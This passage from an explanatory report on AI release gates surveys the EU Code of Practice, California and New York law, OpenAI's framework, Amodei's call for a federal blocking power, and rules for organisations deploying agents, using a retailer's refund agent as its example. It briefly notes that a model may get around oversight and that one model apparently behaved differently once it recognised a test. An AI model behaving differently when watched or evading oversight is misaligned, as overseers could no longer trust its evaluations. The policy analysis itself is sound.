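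The Code therefore requires a gate, but the company writes the condition and judges whether the model meets it. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set different tiers and reach opposite decisions, and both could comply if they justified their choices.

Before putting a model on the market, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. In it, the company justifies its decision and gives the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that it can't pick only the flattering ones. But if one output in ten were troubling, five random samples would include no troubling outputs 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the Code doesn't make the company wait for the Office's approval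 before release.

The Commission can act after a release. Its enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies may comply with the Act without signing the Code, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

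### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer "approaches" reviewing risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The section doesn't forbid any deployment, so a developer could meet this requirement by describing a review that cannot stop a launch.

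But a developer also has to comply with the framework it publishes, so California can hold it to any gate it promises there. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was based on this duty. The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The section doesn't clearly stop a company from loosening a condition, releasing a model the next day and explaining the change three weeks later. The company would still have to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time of release, and it must not make materially false statements about its compliance.

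The law targets very large companies and harms. According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, the revenue threshold for large developers is $500 million, and a catastrophic risk means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, penalties can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law also bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to keep certain employees from reporting problems to the authorities. This protection may matter more than the fine, because outsiders rarely see how a company made a launch decision.

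New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that prohibition and follows California's approach, so it requires developers to describe a gate instead of imposing one. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. An audit can reveal that a developer broke its own rules, but it works as a gate only if the developer must pass it before deploying.

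### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 in response to both California's law and the European Code. Under the framework's release gate, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently minimise that risk.

The gate is most specific for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons, which have three tiers each. A model reaches the second biological tier, for example, if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools or prompts may bring out more.

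The framework is vaguer about loss of control, where most tiers are still exploratory, and it has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which may be visible only as a pattern across many accounts, but such monitoring starts too late to inform the initial decision to release.

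The Code also appears to require measurable tiers for manipulation, because it accepts other criteria only for risks outside a specified list, which includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its document a public summary, so the full version may contain more.

The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI will also reassess a model covered by the EU rules if connecting it to the company's systems materially increases the risk, even without further training.

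### Should a regulator be able to block a release?

Under the Code and the state laws, the developer makes the release decision. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A Senate draft reported in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

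Amodei set out a fuller version on 30 November. It includes tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block training or deployment when a model's safeguards lag behind its abilities. Developers would also have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

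Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside testers would come from a network of organisations with personal and financial ties to Anthropic, and that this network could then influence how Anthropic's competitors are regulated. This risk is real in any small industry whose experts know each other. Lawmakers could reduce it by having the government assign testers and by excluding those with a stake in any developer. The objection is weaker against tests that government agencies run themselves.

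Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

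Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They warn that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Amodei himself acknowledged in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need to make the right decisions.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra support this objection, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. But the objection is a stronger reason to distrust an approval than to deny a regulator the power to refuse one. A regulator could still stop a model that failed openly, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's own tests.

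According to Hot Air's summary, the government may block a model for unacceptable risk after a defined administrative process. This would be a release gate in the sense used for the retailer only if the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, because the developer then cannot release the model until the evidence is complete. If the regulator has to establish the risk instead, the developer could release the model during the investigation.

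Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law based on it. He says the only federal bill the company has backed did none of what Amodei describes. According to Common Dreams, that bill, an industry draft from October, would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock's criticism concerns Anthropic's sincerity rather than the merits of the proposal.

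Congress has not adopted any such power. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may push for a bill, but could face White House resistance.

### Organisations that use AI

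The EU AI Act also covers AI systems built on a model, and its strictest duties for them apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, similar to how the retailer writes its blockers. An organisation that deploys the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

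These duties have not started yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

For agents outside the high-risk list, the main duty is transparency. The European Commission says the transparency rules apply to any agent intended to interact with people. It also says a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is classed as a systemic risk, so European law also treats tool access as a source of risk.

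US federal agencies have a more direct obligation to test. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave them a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI (memorandum M-25-21). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, and must stop using it if it doesn't comply. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt.

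An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after determining in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Agencies must report their waivers and publish a summary. But the memorandum also makes the same officer responsible for promoting the use of AI, which gives the officer a reason to grant waivers. The number of waivers is easier to interpret alongside the number of high-impact systems, because 20 waivers would mean something very different at an agency with 25 such systems than at one with 500.

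### Voluntary guidance

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes two decisions on whether to proceed with an AI system. An organisation makes the first early on, after studying the system's setting and likely effects. It makes the second after measuring the risks, when it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should continue. NIST leaves the thresholds for these decisions to the organisation.

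Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data from the start, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent before deployment and release it gradually.

A companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), proposes ten principles for managing agents' risks. One is "validated deployment", which ties release criteria to the agent's autonomy, capabilities and field of use. Under this principle, the retailer's agent should face stricter conditions when it pays refunds on its own than when it drafts them for staff. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the ten principles varies considerably, and that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and cloud providers.

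### Does the retailer have to test its refund tool?

None of these AI rules obliges the retailer to test its agent before giving it the power to issue refunds.

| Rule | Does it require a gate? | Does it cover the refund tool? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for developers that sign it | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, only a published account | No |
| EU high-risk duties | Yes, in effect, through tests before release | No, because ordinary refunds aren't a listed use |
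| EU transparency rules | No | Yes, but customers only have to know that they are dealing with AI |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, subject to waivers | No, because it binds only federal agencies |
| NIST's and Singapore's guidance | They recommend one | Only if the retailer adopts it |

The agent could become high-risk in law without a new model. Suppose the retailer lets it decide which customers may pay for a sofa in instalments. If the agent assesses their creditworthiness, the law lists that use as high-risk, and the duties would apply from December 2027. The retailer's own high-risk tier should therefore include a legal check whenever the agent takes on a new kind of decision.

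Older laws apply to some of the agent's work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data with measures suited to the risk and, where appropriate, to test those measures regularly. This requirement supports the retailer's blockers for stage B, when the agent starts reading customers' orders. However, the regulation doesn't specify how many test conversations to run, and it doesn't cover refunds paid in error.

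For stage C, the main legal pressure on the retailer is the risk of being held liable after something goes wrong, as Air Canada was. A European court would apply its own law, but the retailer, unlike the airline, could produce dated test results and the payments manager's signed decision.
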